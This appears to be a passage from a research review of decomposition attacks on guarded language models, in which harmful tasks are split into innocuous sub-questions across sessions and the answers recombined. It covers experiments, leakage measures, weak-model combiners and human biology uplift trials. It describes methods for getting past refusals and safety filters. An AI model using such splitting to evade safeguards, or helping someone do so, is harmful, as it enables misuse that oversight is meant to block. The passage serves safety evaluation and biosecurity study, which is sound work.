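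Wu and colleagues also used the 154 deliberately wrong responses to test automated judges. A language model acting as judge accepted 57.8% of them as real successes, and 57.1% when it had web search, so search hardly helped. Souly and colleagues' judge, which scores how specific and convincing a response is, accepted 95.5%. The step-by-step method did best but still accepted 42.2%. Wu and colleagues did not confirm that every response was wrong, so some acceptances may have been correct.

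A novice with a search engine may be in much the same position as the judge with web search. The novice can easily look up a claim but has to know which one to doubt. The order of the steps is even harder to check, because each step can be correct by itself. Wu and colleagues rearranged harmless how-to instructions so that some steps came before others they depended on. Souly and colleagues' judge had accepted nearly all the original instructions, and it changed its verdict on only 1.5% of those when given the rearranged versions.

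Small losses in accuracy also compound over a long task. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking was right 92.4% of the time normally and 87.3% of the time under an average jailbreak, a relative drop of under 6%. If a task needs ten correct answers of that difficulty and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right falls from 45% to 26%, a relative drop of 43%.

That calculation applies to someone who follows every answer as written. An expert who notices the one or two wrong answers can correct them or ask again, losing only a little time. So the jailbreak tax is highest for novices, who have the most to gain from the model's knowledge but are least able to catch and fix its mistakes.

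The restaurant customer at least finds out quickly that a recipe was wrong, but someone who has never made a sauce still won't know whether the problem was the time, the heat or the amount of salt.

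## What is left to the attacker when the parts are asked separately

When an attacker asks for the parts in separate conversations, the guarded model answers each question without a jailbreak. The answers therefore avoid the jailbreak tax, which is the loss of quality that a jailbreak can cause. But the model never works on the whole task, so the attacker has to fit the parts together.

### The combiner's work

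The table uses a harmless example, building a garden shed when the builder can ask about only one part of it in each conversation. It lists what the builder has to do and which steps require knowledge of building.

| Step | Example from the shed | Subject knowledge needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which parts are needed | Realising that the base needs protection from damp, as well as asking about walls and a roof | Yes |
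| Asking for each part with enough context | Giving the roof's span and the local snowfall when asking about rafters | Yes, to know which details change the answer |
| Spotting wrong or missing answers | Noticing that the suggested timber is too thin, or that no answer covers wind | Yes |
| Reconciling answers that rest on different assumptions | Seeing that one answer assumes light metal roofing while another recommends clay tiles, which weigh several times as much | Yes |
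| Putting the answers in order | Laying the damp protection before putting up the walls | Some, because common sense settles much of the order but not all of it |
| Carrying out the result | Cutting straight, and feeling when a screw is about to split the wood | Mostly tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down |

A builder who gets stuck can ask the model for help with any of this. It will list the parts of a shed, or compare two answers and point out that the rafters are too weak for the tiles. An attacker has less freedom, because a request for a complete list of parts describes the whole task, and the model may refuse it. Pasting several answers into one conversation has the same drawback. Any joining the attacker asks the guarded model to do also shows the provider more of the task.

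The attacker faces a similar conflict over how much context to include in each question. With too little, the model gives a general answer or none, but if the context reveals the question's purpose, the model may refuse. To find an amount in between, the attacker has to know which details the answer depends on.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) show the value of knowing the parts in advance, using a list an expert had already written. They gave nine models the same parts of two harmful goals in three ways. The average success rate was 18.7% when one message contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a separate session. Two models showed no meaningful gain from the separation.

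The 37.4% therefore applies to an attacker who already knows how to divide the task. The researchers' program also did another of the combiner's jobs by carrying results from earlier sessions into later ones where needed. An attempt counted as a success if the collected results covered at least half of an equally weighted checklist. A novice may not know what is missing from such a result, though an expert might be able to supply it.

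Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the sessions were separate. In other failed attempts, an early part went wrong and left the later sessions without the context they needed. It isn't clear how common this was, because the grading model put every failure that wasn't a clear refusal in one category.

The work of joining the answers also grows faster than the number of parts. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) argues that joining by hand becomes impractical as the number of interdependent parts rises. The paper did not test this on people, but arithmetic supports it. Four answers form 6 pairs that could conflict, and 20 answers form 190. Most pairs won't conflict, but someone without subject knowledge can't tell which ones need checking.

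### Learning a forbidden answer from permitted ones

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers by what they are trying to get, because a search of the separate answers may find no forbidden content.

A security adversary tries to force the model to produce a forbidden output, as in jailbreaks, including single-prompt reconstruction. The attack either succeeds or fails, and anyone who knows which outputs are forbidden can check. An inferential adversary tries to work out forbidden information from outputs that are each permitted. This attack can succeed to varying degrees, depending on what the attacker believes after reading the answers.

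Glukhov and colleagues measure this change in belief as impermissible information leakage:

leakage = p_after × ln(p_after ÷ p_before)

Here p_before is the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before questioning the model, p_after is the probability afterwards, and ln is the natural logarithm. Two attackers whose belief in the correct answer rises ninefold can get very different results:

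- From 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9 = 0.9 × 2.197 = 1.98.
- From 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage is 0.009 × ln 9 = 0.009 × 2.197 = 0.02.

A measure that used only the logarithm would give both attackers 2.197, even though the first is now fairly sure of the correct answer and the second still gives it less than a 1% chance. Glukhov and colleagues multiply the logarithm by the final belief because the second attacker has learned almost nothing usable.

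Both probabilities belong to the person or model that joins the answers. The guarded model's text affects the result only through what the combiner makes of it, so the same text can leak different amounts to different people. Suppose three people read the same set of answers and then choose among four options:

| Combiner | Belief in the correct option before | Belief after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
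| Someone who can't relate the answers to the question | 25% | 30% | 0.05 |
| Someone with enough training to use them | 25% | 90% | 1.15 |
| An expert who nearly knew already | 85% | 95% | 0.11 |

The answers leak most to the person in the middle row, who needs them and knows enough to use them. By this measure, knowing more increases what an attacker gains from the model only up to a point. The expert ends up with the firmest belief, but little of it comes from the model. Uplift likewise counts only what the model adds.

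The formula can score someone misled by the answers almost the same as someone who learned nothing. If a fourth person starts at 25% and a bad combination of answers lowers their belief in the correct option to 5%, the leakage is −0.08. This suits Glukhov and colleagues' purpose, since they consider it perfectly acceptable for an attacker to become certain of a harmless wrong answer. The measure does not record how sure the attacker is of the mistake, or what they might do because of it.

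Since leakage depends on the reader, a provider that wants to guarantee a limit on it must choose which readers to plan for. Glukhov and colleagues define the guarantee by the worst case, which is the most that any attacker in a set with different starting beliefs could learn by asking the most revealing questions. A limit strict enough for that attacker also restricts what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with the forbidden subject.

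Limiting what each answer leaks isn't enough either. If no single answer may leak more than ε, Glukhov and colleagues prove that k separate conversations leak at most k × ε plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. That term is zero if the answers are independent, given what the attacker already believes. Otherwise, two answers that reveal little separately may settle a question together. In the shed example, neither the rafter spacing nor the weight of the tiles shows that the roof will sag, but a builder who has both and understands them can work it out.

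### What their experiment tested

Glukhov and colleagues tried the idea with small language models as attackers. They used 744 questions from WMDP, a public collection of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous biological, chemical and computer-security knowledge. At least one of two safety filters had flagged each question, so asking it directly would trigger a block. The attacking model wrote three smaller questions, received answers from a larger guarded model, wrote up to three more, and then chose an option for the original question.

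Asking the parts separately leaked more information on average than a jailbreak method in which the attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt, and it triggered the filters less often. The smallest of the three attacking models generally extracted the most. This is consistent with leakage depending on the model that combines the answers, but Glukhov and colleagues warn against ranking the models this way because each started with different beliefs. Each model also wrote its own questions, so differences in leakage may come from how the models split the task as well as how they combined the answers.

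The failures resemble the first two steps in the shed table. Although its instructions stressed that each question had to make sense by itself, the attacking model often left out information the guarded model needed to answer, and the guarded model replied with a request for more. This was a particular problem for computer-security questions, many of which depend on details in the original.

In other cases, the smaller question repeated the original. The answer to some questions is a plain fact, such as a value from a reference table, and Glukhov and colleagues think these questions probably have no good split, because there is nothing to reason from. The attacker can only ask for such a fact outright, so skill at combining answers doesn't help.

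The multiple-choice format makes the attacker's work easier in one respect, because the attacking model only has to pick the correct option out of four. A person with a real task has to produce an answer without a list of options to check it against.

Brown and colleagues also object to the choice of questions. In their tests, two versions of Claude Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, and splitting these questions gave worse results than asking them directly. Glukhov and colleagues had chosen questions that their added filters would block, so the objection doesn't invalidate their comparison with the jailbreak. But an attacker could have asked a leading model most such questions directly and gotten a better answer, without having to combine partial answers.

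### Who chooses the split

A person can choose how to divide a task once and then leave the rest to models. Jones and colleagues, in a paper at the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, call this manual decomposition. In their tests, a person chose one pattern for a whole category of tasks. A strong model produced a difficult but harmless piece of work, and a weak model then changed it into the harmful version.

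In automated decomposition, the weak model proposed three harmless tasks related to the original task. The strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when it attempted the original task.

The table compares each pair of models with each model working alone. The "alone" columns give the model's better result from either making a single request or splitting the task and using that model for every part.

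| Task | Who chose the split | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code with a deliberate security flaw | A person | Llama 2 70B: 3.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 42.7% |
| Program code with a deliberate security flaw | A person | Mistral 7B: 24.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 49.7% |
| Program code with a deliberate security flaw | A person | Mixtral 8x7B: 25.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 31.3% |
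| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | A person | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 2% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | The weak model | Mistral 7B: 2.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Hacking scripts | The weak model | Mixtral 8x7B: 10.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 1.5% | 21.5% |

In every row, the pair did better than either model alone. The gains were largest where a person had chosen the split, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the larger gains to that choice. A harmless program and a flawed one share most of their code, so the weak model only had to make a small change. For the hacking scripts, it had to work out how to solve its own problem from three solutions to other problems.

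A weak model's performance on its own poorly predicted how well it used the strong model's work. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B produced flawed code at almost the same rate alone. When they had Claude 3 Opus's code to edit, Mistral's rate rose by 25 percentage points and Mixtral's by 6.

A weak model joined the answers in every case, even in manual decomposition, where a person supplied the knowledge of how to divide the task, once and in advance. Jones and colleagues chose this design because they mainly studied misuse that runs automatically.

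The tests also gave the attacker no help in telling good results from bad ones. GPT-4 graded the programs, and Jones and colleagues admit that even some of them struggled to judge correctness without a language model's help. Even with the best pair in the table, about half of the results failed, and a failed program can still run without errors.

Brown and colleagues' more basic criticism is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the hacking tasks Jones and colleagues give as examples. If a strong model will do the whole task when asked, the pair's success can't count as uplift.

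In the original tests, two of the three strong models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, refused the hacking tasks at least 96% of the time, while the third, Claude 3 Haiku, answered some of them. This is compatible with what Brown and colleagues found, because their finding concerns different models and they mention only the published examples, with no count for all 130 tasks. But an attacker can choose whichever capable model is most willing to help. Compared with using that model alone, the uplift from the pair could be much smaller than the table suggests, at least for the hacking scripts. Brown and colleagues built their own benchmark, with a weak model as combiner, partly to avoid this problem.

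Russinovich and colleagues also required that the strong model refuse each cybersecurity task when asked for it whole, although they added instructions to make it stricter. The strong model had to be able to do the task, and the weak model had to have failed it alone. The weak model could then consult the strong one as it worked. With the same strong model to consult, a larger weak model completed 8 of its 14 tasks, and a smaller one from the same family completed 2 of 21.

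The two sets of tasks differ because each contains only tasks that its combiner could not do alone. This probably makes the smaller model's result look better than it should, since its set could include tasks that the larger model could do alone. Russinovich and colleagues conclude that the limits lie in dividing the task, keeping track of progress, checking intermediate results and fitting the answers in, which are largely the same jobs that the shed builder has.

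Other tests can't detect such differences because they never change the combiner. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment with 600 harmful goals, each split into five questions. It used the same components to split the goals and combine the answers every time, and varied only the model that answered the questions. That design suits a comparison of guarded models, but it can't show how a better or worse combiner would have changed the results.

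### Two cases in which people did the joining

Real cases have the opposite weakness. People did the joining, but nobody measured how much the model helped them.

The man who set off the vehicle explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 was a Special Forces intelligence sergeant with many years of military service, according to Gazeta's *O soldado de elite do Exército dos EUA que estava em carro*. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and where to buy fireworks. But TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast* reports that officials did not disclose what answers he received about explosives or firearms.

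The missing answers affect how much weight to give the sheriff's description of the case. In MS NOW's *New Year's incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror*, he calls it the first incident he knows of on US soil in which someone used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. The police account establishes that the man asked for help, but without ChatGPT's answers, nobody outside the investigation can judge whether they were correct, whether the man used them, or whether they told him anything he didn't already know.

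The Media Line's *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect’s Use of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI said its systems provide publicly available information and warn against harmful or illegal activities. If the answers contained only public information, the model may have saved him some searching, which would be a small uplift for someone who could find and understand the same material elsewhere. Public information could still help a person who didn't know what to search for, but his training makes it less likely that he needed that help.

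The result was also crude. A federal explosives investigator quoted in an earlier TRT World report said that the level of sophistication was "not what we would expect" from someone with the attacker's military experience. He spoke several days before police announced the use of ChatGPT, so he was not assessing the model's contribution. Still, relevant experience and a chatbot together did not guarantee a sophisticated result, though his remark can't show whether the device would have been any different without the chatbot.

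The fraudulent job applicants in OpenAI's threat report of February 2025 needed much less specialist knowledge to combine the answers they got. Anyone who has applied for a job knows roughly what the parts are and what order they come in. The applicants did have to keep their invented careers consistent between, for example, a cover letter and an interview answer, but that mainly takes careful notes, and an applicant can check most of it by rereading.

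The model's contribution is clearer here, because an applicant can use cover letters and interview answers almost as they are. This probably most helped applicants who could not have written convincingly in the employer's language or about the technical work. The applicants still had to get through the interviews and, if hired, do enough of the job to keep it.

Brown and colleagues describe the outcome as uplift, but they don't report how many applicants got jobs or how the applicants would have done without the model. People can also write a false application themselves or pay someone else to do it. An applicant who already wrote well may have gained mostly speed, which is still valuable to someone applying for many jobs at once.

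## What happens when a weak model stands in for the human

The experiment that comes closest to measuring the combiner's contribution used no human participants. Brown and colleagues gave both of the attacker's jobs, splitting the question and joining the answers, to Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good home computer. They argue that a model this weak can stand in for a person without expertise because it can't answer the original questions alone. They first published the work in June 2025 and later added results for newer models such as GPT-5.

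### Choosing the questions

The test consists of multiple-choice biology questions with four options each. A question had to pass three filters:

- **Difficulty.** The small model had to fail it. Otherwise the attacker would need no help.
- **Harmfulness.** Guarded models had to refuse it. Otherwise the attacker could ask for the answer outright.
- **Correctness.** Strong models had to be able to answer it. The paper assumes that evaluators have access to strong models without refusal training, and can use agreement between them to check the answers.

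Very few questions pass all three. GPT-4.1 wrote 7,500 candidates over three rounds, and 57 passed, less than 1%. Brown and colleagues then removed the seven most similar, leaving 50. They also tried difficult mathematics and the requests in standard jailbreak tests, but found no question in either that was both difficult and refused. Models have no reason to refuse mathematics, and the standard harmful requests are mostly too easy.

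With only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Agreement between strong models is also weaker evidence than an expert's check. If those models share a mistake, a guarded model may well repeat it, and the small model would then be marked correct for giving the same wrong answer.

### What the pair scored

Brown and colleagues define uplift as

Δ = r_attack − r_weak

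Here r_attack is the share of questions that the attacker answers correctly with the guarded model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model answers correctly without that help. The table gives the scores with Qwen2.5-7B as combiner. In the last column, a version of Qwen2.5-7B given extra training in splitting questions wrote the parts.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Split by the untrained small model | Split by the trained version |
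|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 52.0% | 68.8% |

GPT-5's direct score is far below the 25% that random guessing would give, because refusals count as wrong answers. This makes the guarded model seem to help an attacker more than it does, since random guessing alone would raise the score by 24 points.

Guessing inflates the other scores too. If the small model works out some answers from GPT-5's replies and guesses the rest at random, a score of 45.3% means that it worked out about 27% of the answers and guessed about another 18% correctly.

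Still, the guarded model clearly helped. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the smaller questions, answered them and joined the answers itself, it scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on the number of parts. Breaking the question up and thinking for longer was not enough without better answers to the parts.

Two further results support this reading. When Brown and colleagues paired a larger open-weight model, Mixtral-8x22B, with GPT-4.1, the pair's accuracy rose steadily as the number of parts increased, while Mixtral's accuracy stayed about the same when it answered the parts itself. On WMDP, as already mentioned, splitting gave worse answers than asking directly. If splitting worked simply by making models do more computing, it should have helped there too.

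The WMDP result also shows that performance drops when the last step moves to a weaker model. An attacker accepts that drop only because the stronger model would refuse.

Splitting also outperformed four established jailbreaks when every method was limited to 12 calls to the guarded model. An equal limit is fair in one sense, but it restricts jailbreaks that rely on repeated attempts, so the difference might be smaller for an attacker willing to make more calls.

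A second set, of 15 cybersecurity questions, showed smaller uplift. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to guarded models refusing fewer of those questions when asked directly. That would explain a smaller advantage over asking the guarded model directly, but the uplift formula subtracts the weak model's score, which doesn't depend on how often the guarded model refuses.

### How the baseline changes the uplift

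The next table shows the untrained splitter's scores minus each of four baselines. Qwen3-235B, in the last row, is a much larger open-weight model from the same developer as Qwen2.5-7B.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Gain with GPT-5, in points | Gain with o3, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guarded model, asked directly | 1.3% (GPT-5), 31.3% (o3) | 44.0 | 20.7 |
| Random guessing | 25% | 20.3 | 27.0 |
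| Qwen2.5-7B doing all three jobs, best result | 33.2% | 12.1 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, asked directly | 73% | −27.7 | −21.0 |

GPT-5 appears to help the attacker about twice as much as o3 when the baseline is a direct request, but o3 helps more when the baseline is guessing or the small model's own work. The order changes because GPT-5 refuses nearly everything when asked directly, so its direct-request baseline is very low. A developer that compared models using that baseline would penalise the one with stricter refusals.

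The first row measures how well the attack gets around refusals, which is closer to an attack success rate. The third row is the best estimate of what the guarded model adds for an attacker who has only Qwen2.5-7B, and it excludes any benefit from splitting alone.

The last row matters most for an attacker with a wider choice of models, whose best alternative to splitting the task is to use a stronger model. Qwen3-235B alone did much better than Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5's help. Even the best result from splitting, 68.8% with o3 and the trained splitter, was slightly below Qwen3-235B's score. The first filter therefore selected questions that are too hard for one small model, but not for open-weight models in general.

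Qwen3-235B needs far more expensive hardware, although an attacker could rent it. Hardware doesn't fully explain the difference, because the older and smaller Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% on its own. Newer open-weight models would probably raise the baseline again, so a set of questions like this one becomes outdated as a measure of uplift.

### Stronger models as splitter and combiner

An attacker who can run a large open-weight model can use it together with the guarded model. Brown and colleagues had four such models split the tasks and combine the answers, with GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 answering the parts. Kimi K2's solo score is calculated here from its reported gain with Gemini 2.5.

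| Splitter and combiner | Score alone | With GPT-5 | Gain | With Gemini 2.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | +10 | 88% | +20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 | 85% | +12 |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | +26 | 83% | +33 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | +37 | 81% | +47 |

Qwen3-235B scored 73% with help from GPT-5, the guarded model, which is no better than it scored alone. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 45.3% with the same help. So a better combiner can end higher and still gain less, because it needed less help.

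Qwen3-235B gained 12 points from Gemini 2.5 and zero from GPT-5, so it still had something to learn. GPT-5's answers to the parts may have been less informative, perhaps because it was more cautious about them, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell. The gain of zero also has an uncertainty of 6 points either way.

A large gain can be misleading, as it is for Llama-3.1-405B. The model scored 34% on its own, partly because it refused some of the questions. If it is right about 70% of the time when it answers, it refused roughly half of them. An attacker could retrain it to stop refusing, which would raise its own score to about 70% and leave GPT-5 with almost nothing to add.

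Refusals also affect the baselines of other open-weight models, by different amounts. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, tested 52 models in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Refusal rates on dangerous biology prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, but every open-weight model refused fewer than half. A model's baseline score can therefore reflect its safety training as much as its knowledge of biology. Evaluators should remove the refusals before they measure uplift, because a real attacker would remove them.

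Some of Llama's 37 points may not have come from GPT-5's knowledge. The combiner has to read the original harmful question, and Llama evidently refused much less often when that question came with a set of related answers. The extra text may have made Llama more likely to answer, whatever the text contained. Having Llama answer its own smaller questions and then combine the answers would separate this effect from the effect of GPT-5's knowledge.

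The two Qwen2.5 models give the closest comparison between a weak combiner and a strong one, since they belong to the same generation and differ mainly in size. With GPT-5 answering the parts, the small one reached 45.3% and the large one 78%. The large model may also have written better questions, so the 33-point difference covers both writing questions and combining answers, along with whatever the large model already knew. Brown and colleagues add that they spent less time adjusting the setup for the four large models, whose scores could probably improve.

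### Splitting can improve while combining stays the same

The trained splitter gives a cleaner comparison, because Brown and colleagues trained only the model that writes the parts and left the combiner unchanged. Better splitting alone raised the score by 16.8 points with o3, or about eight questions out of 50. It raised the score by 5.3 points with GPT-5, which is weak evidence because it amounts to fewer than three questions.

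The training data contained nothing harmful. The small model learned from 700 ordinary quiz questions that another model, o3-mini, had divided into parts. One question, a reading exercise about school life in Australia, asked whether pupils in a computer class are quiet, noisy, happy or sad. The parts asked what the pupils were doing, whether the missing word was more likely to describe noise or emotion, and which of the four words means a low level of sound.

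Even strict refusal training on the teaching model can't prevent someone from using it to improve a splitter, because the requests contain nothing for the model to refuse.

The training didn't make the small model better at biology. When the trained version wrote the parts but the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B answered and joined them, scores were about the same as before:

| Number of parts | Untrained splitter | Trained splitter |
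|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.6% | 29.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 31.2% |
| 9 | 33.2% | 32.4% |

The splitter's skill helped only when a strong model answered its questions, since good questions are of little use if the model answering them doesn't know the subject.

Dividing a harmful project may be harder to learn than splitting the questions in this test. The splitter here receives a finished question with four possible answers, and can often write one smaller question about each option. Someone building a shed can likewise ask about each of four named timbers, but realising that the shed needs protection from damp is harder because no list of options mentions it.

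Even on multiple-choice questions, splitting sometimes fails because the guarded model refuses one of the parts. Brown and colleagues tried jailbreaking the refused parts on 126 easier questions, with a small Llama model as the guarded one. Splitting alone scored 84%, and adding the jailbreak raised the score to 87%, a gain of about four questions. Brown and colleagues note that the jailbreaks would probably make the attack easier to detect.

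There is no matching experiment in which only the combiner had extra training. The results therefore show that skill at splitting matters on its own, but not how much a better combiner alone would help.

### How closely a weak model resembles a novice

A model is a practical substitute for a person because it costs little, can repeat the same test hundreds of times, and avoids the need to teach volunteers anything dangerous. Experiments with people are also scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed the existing studies of harmful uplift, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found samples that were too small, missing control groups, and methods too different to compare.

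Qwen2.5-7B stands in for a human attacker who doesn't know the answers because it can't answer the questions itself. But failing these questions doesn't show that it is as uninformed as a human novice. It scores at chance because the researchers selected questions that it fails. It was still trained on a large amount of biology text and may be able to interpret every term in GPT-5's replies, while someone who has never studied the subject may have to look up half the words before starting to combine the replies.

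As in Glukhov and colleagues' test, the answer options also make the combiner's job easier. Suppose the restaurant customer from the sauce example has a note that a 5-litre batch simmers for 50 minutes, and wants to know how long 2 litres should take. If the options are 20, 50, 80 and 110 minutes, the customer only has to realise that less sauce needs less time, because 20 is the only option under 50. Without the options, the customer has to work out that the time depends on how much water must boil off, and then calculate the answer.

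The options can also mislead, since 50 minutes is one of them and matches the note exactly. But a wrong choice in a multiple-choice test has no consequences, and the small model must always choose an option. A person with a real task must also decide whether an answer is reliable enough to act on or to ask again.

The test also requires only a letter as its final answer, so nothing has to be carried out. High scores on written questions are weak evidence of practical ability, even when the same model does both kinds of work. SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and they exceeded every expert's score on its written biology tests. SecureBio called performance "strong albeit less conclusive" on tasks that the model had to carry out as an agent. The model did those tasks on a computer, while a person in a laboratory also needs tacit knowledge that no text supplies.

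A more basic problem is that people and models fail in different ways. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people were randomly assigned to work through medical scenarios using either one of three language models or any other source they liked. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using other sources.

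The study also had simulated patients talk to the models, and the results did not predict how people would fail. That is a reason for caution when replacing the person with a model, though the study did not directly test decomposition. Its participants were members of the public with a made-up illness, and an attacker may be more persistent. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also now old.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users who worked through the same 165 tasks with a software agent. The agents succeeded more often with the simulated users, perhaps because those users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style, and showed little of the frustration or ambiguity that real people did.

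A small model that joins answers has some of the same advantages. It doesn't get bored, so it may process the twelfth answer as carefully as the first, and it doesn't lose notes or put off the work. In these respects, Brown and colleagues may overestimate what a novice could do with the same answers.

In other respects they may underestimate it. Their small model writes all its questions before it sees any answers, so it can't follow up on an unclear answer. A person can ask again, search the web or call a friend who studied chemistry. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models outperformed people who had only the internet on computer-based biology tasks, so at least some people can make good use of what a model provides.

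It isn't clear which of these errors is larger. One way to find out would be to give people without biology training the same questions, along with GPT-5's answers to the parts. If they scored about 45%, the small model would be a reasonable substitute for this one job. Repeating the test without the answer options would show how much the score depended on them. The content would have to be harmless, and questions about building regulations or tax law could be difficult enough.

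The results are easier to interpret if the small model is treated as a tool for the attacker. Anyone can download Qwen2.5-7B, have it split a question and join the answers, and copy out the result without understanding it. On these questions, such a person would get about 45% right with GPT-5, regardless of their own skill at combining answers, but would have no way to tell which answers were wrong.

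## What trials with people show about novices and experts

Trials with human participants can measure how well a person uses a capable model's answers, which tests with a small stand-in model can't. But no published trial appears to have had people split a task that a model refuses and join the answers themselves. The known trials gave participants either ordinary access to leading models or access to versions with some safeguards removed, and participants could ask for help with the whole task.

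The trials are only indirect evidence of how well people combine answers. Someone who works with a model for weeks collects hundreds of separate answers and does much of the work of combining them, but doesn't have to divide the task or hide its purpose, so the trials probably show an easier version of the attacker's job.

In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI published studies of people planning and looking up information with and without a model. The studies tested only written work, so nobody had to carry out a plan.

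### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial that required practical work. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

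Participants worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, on five tasks modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The instructions stated only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work by hand. The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants had little reason to split a question to get it answered.

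The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is consistent with models having no effect on completion or a moderate effect in either direction.

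After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. The result suggests that access to AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no benefit, although the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%. Its upper end may be more useful, since it suggests that a threefold gain is unlikely for these participants and AI models.

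The group with models also got further before failing. A larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. Models seem to have helped people get started and keep going, but they did not measurably increase how many finished the core sequence.

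### What held the novices back

Tacit knowledge may be part of the explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better from a demonstration than from text.

The same trial also counts against this explanation. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one.

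Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure in the right order, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that no document describes. They point out that US universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Most of those graduates had teachers, so the cell-growing result is better evidence about someone working alone.

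The slow end of that range matters most for a person joining answers, because checking a combined plan is more like diagnosis than pipetting. Jia and colleagues add that some expert judgment may be hard to acquire but unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. If so, an attacker could complete some tasks without it.

Participants may also have lacked skill with language models. They all had four hours of training in using them, but usage in the model group ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out why an experiment failed.

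Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at growing cells, but their estimate was imprecise and was also consistent with heavy use more than doubling the odds of success. One of the researchers who ran the trial, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that such a trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it. It may therefore underestimate what people with more practice could do.

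A third difficulty was recognising bad advice. An expert can judge a suggestion and ask a pointed follow-up question, while a novice may not know that anything is wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, as saying that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the DNA task, people with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but chose the correct ones about as often.

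Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to rate them as less helpful, while those without models grew more convinced that one would have helped. But people can doubt a model in general without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

### Right parts, wrong combination

A later analysis of the DNA task, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, comes closest to showing that people fail at combining the pieces. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to trace where participants who used models went wrong. Before any hands-on work, participants had to decide which of the supplied parts belonged together and which method would join them, and they could have made both decisions at a computer.

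| Stage of the DNA task | People remaining, out of 77 with models |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right parts in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Made both correct products | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, because their requests included the right parts. But many had requested several parts and later put the wrong ones together. Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed, 31 had chosen the wrong parts or method, and the other 17 failed after choosing correctly.

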